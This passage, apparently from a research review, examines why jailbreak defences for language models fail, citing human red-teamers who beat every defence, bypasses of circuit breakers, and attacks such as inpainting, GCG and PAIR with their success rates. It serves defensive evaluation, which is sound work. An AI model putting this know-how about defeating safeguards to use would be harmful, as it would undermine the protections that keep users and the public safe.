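In one competition, more than 500 participants defeated every defence they faced. An automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. A defence that withstands the available automated attacks may therefore still fail against people.

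Other researchers had reached a similar result for circuit breakers. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that Schwinn and Geisler achieved a 100% success rate against both released models with only three changes to an attack from the original evaluation. It also reports that Bailey and colleagues systematically bypassed leading defences that work on a model's internal representations.

Nasr and colleagues attribute the failures of trained defences to fixed or weak training attacks. They cite research on image classifiers, where adversarial training gave meaningful robustness only if it searched for new perturbations throughout training, and then only against the kinds of perturbation it searched. LAT and embedding attacks search throughout training, which is a reason to expect more from them than from a fixed list of attacks. But they search small changes to activations or embeddings, while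 real attackers rewrite the whole prompt, so the image results don't guarantee robustness to those attacks. Nasr and colleagues did not test LAT. Their explanation fits circuit breakers poorly, because that method trains on harmful answers and uses no attack texts.

The closest test of consistency training against unseen attacks is Han and colleagues' trained attacker, but it had learned only from the kind of jailbreak that the defences had already been trained on.

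### Why a low benchmark score does not establish robustness

A benchmark estimates how often a particular collection of attacks succeeds, but an attacker needs only one that works. Inpainting succeeded on 88% of behaviours against the embedding-trained Llama model. GCG, PAIR, Best-of-N and repeated plain requests each succeeded on 13% or fewer, so an evaluation without inpainting would have made the model look quite safe.

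Small samples can also miss a real weakness. An attack with a true success rate of 3% would fail in all of 100 independent attempts about 5% of the time, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. But someone who could make another 100 such attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. This calculation favours the defence, since it assumes that the attacker learns nothing from the failures.

The grader can also count a failed attack as a success or miss a successful one. Nasr and colleagues warn that automated graders are models that an attack can fool, so they checked their successful attacks by hand. They conclude that an evaluation can fail to break a defence but can never prove it robust. Such a failure is stronger evidence of robustness when the evaluators tried harder to break the defence. Nasr and colleagues recommend that researchers spend time attacking their own defences by hand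 and release them in a form that others can easily attack.
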